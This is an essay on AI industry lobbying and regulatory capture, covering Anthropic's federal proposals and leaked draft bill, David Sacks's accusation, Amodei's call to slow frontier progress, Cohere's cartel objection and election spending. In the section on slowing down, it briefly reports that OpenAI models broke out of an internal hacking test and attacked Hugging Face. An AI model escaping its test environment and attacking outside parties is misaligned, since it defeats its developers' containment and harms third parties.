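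Google's and Nvidia's positions are harder to link to particular bills. According to the Revolving Door Project, Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI founded AI Progress, which praised a House task force report that suggested studying preemption. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. Andreessen Horowitz wants Congress to displace state rules on how companies develop models. Chamber of Progress, which had fought SB 53, asked the incoming Congress in November 2026 to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

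### What Anthropic asked Congress for

The companies' federal proposals are more informative than their endorsements of state legislation, because the companies wrote the proposals themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic published frameworks eight days apart in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that the evaluator in OpenAI's framework could not block a release, whereas Anthropic's framework would let the government block or reverse one. The same month, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards*.

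In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes and proposed that a qualified outsider test each model for cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that speeds up the other three. Government would license and inspect the testers, or do the testing itself.

This proposal is the closest any leading company has come in recent years to proposing a license, so it deserves suspicion as a possible attempt to keep out competitors. The thresholds partly reduce that suspicion. Anthropic (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, but the spending threshold is about three times the one in the FRONTIER Act's middle tier. Start-ups would be exempt,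 but the rules would cover the well-funded challengers, which are the companies most likely to take Anthropic's customers.

Then Anthropic changed its position. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. No other agency could suspend a model.

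Anthropic's draft bill would have a court weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market. Evaluators could certify themselves under the draft, and Commerce could never set standards for them. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall, but better on company security and automated AI research.

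A year earlier, Anthropic had wanted regulators to be able to update their rules. Its draft would have prevented that and displaced state laws.

A desire to keep out competitors doesn't explain this well, since self-certified evaluators are cheap for every company. Fear of a worse alternative explains it well, if the alternatives include an administration that had imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks the company feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone. Such a fear is a good reason to want a court involved, but it doesn't explain why the evaluators would need no license.

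After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. On November 30, Amodei set out new principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including outside testing, evaluators embedded in companies, and speed limits on AI systems that build their successors. According to Parekh (2026), Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit internally. A sincerely concerned company would be likely to limit itself before its rivals had to, though Anthropic can lift a voluntary limit at any time.

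### Sacks against Anthropic

The best-known accusation came on October 14, 2025, when David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising the White House on AI, replied to a post by Clark. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

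Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei published a longer reply, in which he stressed Anthropic's common ground with Vice President JD Vance, said that start-ups were among its most important customers, and noted that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman sided with Anthropic, according to Nolan (2025) in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

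Amodei had the stronger argument on SB 53, because hardly any start-up trains a model large enough to fall under the law. Sacks also overstated Anthropic's part in the state bills, which had their own sponsors and supporters. His charge would have been stronger against the June 2026 framework, under which the government could keep a challenger's model off the market. He repeated the charge that August on the podcast he co-hosts, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

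### The call to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed that the industry slow the improvement of its models, partly because OpenAI's models had broken out of an internal hacking test in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes three steps: companies admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators and wanted governments to require other frontier companies to do the same. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei asked the US government to mediate the second step or grant a narrow antitrust waiver for it.

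Altman agreed within a day and promised in a post that OpenAI would admit evaluators too (quoted in Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Musk was also favorable.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, responded the next day in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them, calling the plan a cartel. His main precedent was American bond ratings. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission recognized three rating firms and published no criteria for joining them. By his account, there were still only three 25 years later, and the firms were taking payment from the issuers they rated when they gave subprime mortgage securities top ratings.

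The precedent applies more closely to a closed list of evaluators than to a slowdown. If officials approved METR, the evaluator that Amodei names as an example, without ever saying how other groups could qualify, they would repeat the commission's mistake. Publishing the criteria for approval would avoid it.

Whether a slowdown protects the leading companies depends on which companies it slows. Suppose a leading model scores 100 on some index, a challenger's scores 70, and both gain 10 points a month. The challenger is then three months behind. A limit that halves only the leader's pace lets the challenger catch up in six months. A limit that halves both companies' pace leaves the gap at 30 points, but the challenger needs six months instead of three to reach the leader's present score. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage." He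 meant that a careful company would not lose ground to a careless one, but the same protection would also help the leading company stay ahead. A limit that applied only above the current frontier would be much harder to call a cartel.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares Amodei's worry about a commercial race but distrusts him as the person raising it. Anthropic was winning that race, preparing to sell shares to the public and reporting two consecutive profitable quarters. Albergotti (2026) argues that pacing has more to do with business models than with AI models. A company about to go public would save money if its rivals agreed to spend less on training.

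Gomez also has a business to promote. Cohere sells governments and banks an alternative to the big American labs. Fortune (2026) reported that it agreed in April to buy Germany's Aleph Alpha, and that the combined company would be worth about $20 billion. The companies presented the merger as a commercial expression of a technology alliance between Canada and Germany. Rules written in Silicon Valley would hurt that business, and so would customers believing that only the largest labs are safe.

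### Lobbying and campaign money

Opponents of strict rules have announced far more election spending than supporters. The figures below were public by February 2026, nine months before the midterm elections, so final totals were probably higher.

| Spender | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, funded largely by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Elections; wants one light national standard instead of state rules | $125 million raised in 2025 |
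| Meta | State elections | $65 million planned |
| Anthropic | Gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards | $20 million |
| Meta | Federal lobbying, 2025 | About $26 million |
| Nvidia | Federal lobbying, 2025 | About $5 million |
| Anthropic | Federal lobbying, 2025 | About $3 million |
| OpenAI | Federal lobbying, 2025 | About $3 million |

Leading the Future and Meta together had about $190 million for elections, more than nine times Anthropic's gift. Leading the Future chose Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, as its first target when he ran for Congress. The lobbying figures are a cruder measure than the election money, because Meta also lobbies on children's safety, privacy and many other issues.

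It is hard to assign a company a single motive. Brockman and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million while OpenAI was telling Illinois that it welcomed state leadership on frontier safety.

Companies on the other side of the debate also have a financial stake in it. Andreessen Horowitz presents itself as the defender of small technology companies and has invested in many, but it has also invested in OpenAI, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, the lab that inspired the term "Ilya loophole". Nvidia earns more when more companies train more models, and the chip export controls that Anthropic supports reduce its sales in China. It also benefits from free models that run on its chips. In July 2026 it joined Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mozilla and others in an alliance to build open security tools, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

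Most of this spending aims to reduce rules or replace state rules with lighter federal ones. That fits Ball's view that the technology industry seldom lobbies for moats, and it suggests that corrosive capture is the more immediate danger. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reported that the Tech Oversight Project made that complaint about the June draft, arguing that it favored OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic by requiring less of them than state law did.

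### Motives and effects

Companies choose which positions to make public, and they know who will read them. Anthropic's leaked draft is valuable because the company wrote it for legislators and did not expect critics to see it. Nobody has leaked an equivalent document from Google or Meta, so Anthropic may look less consistent than its rivals only because more of its lobbying is visible.

Even knowing all of a company's motives for supporting or opposing a rule would not establish the rule's effects. Large technology companies lobbied hard to soften Europe's privacy law, yet Google and Facebook gained market share among suppliers to websites after it took effect. A leading company can oppose a rule because of its cost, even though the rule may end up hurting its competitors more.

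A company may support a rule that would benefit it, and the rule may still be a good one. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that bans on Sunday liquor sales had two sets of supporters, Baptists who disapproved of drinking and bootleggers who wanted the legal shops closed. The bootleggers' profits do not show whether the ban was wise. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, resisted controls for years, then supported international limits in 1986, when it was working on substitutes it stood to sell. The treaty that followed, the Montreal Protocol, has nearly eliminated those chemicals, and the ozone layer is recovering.
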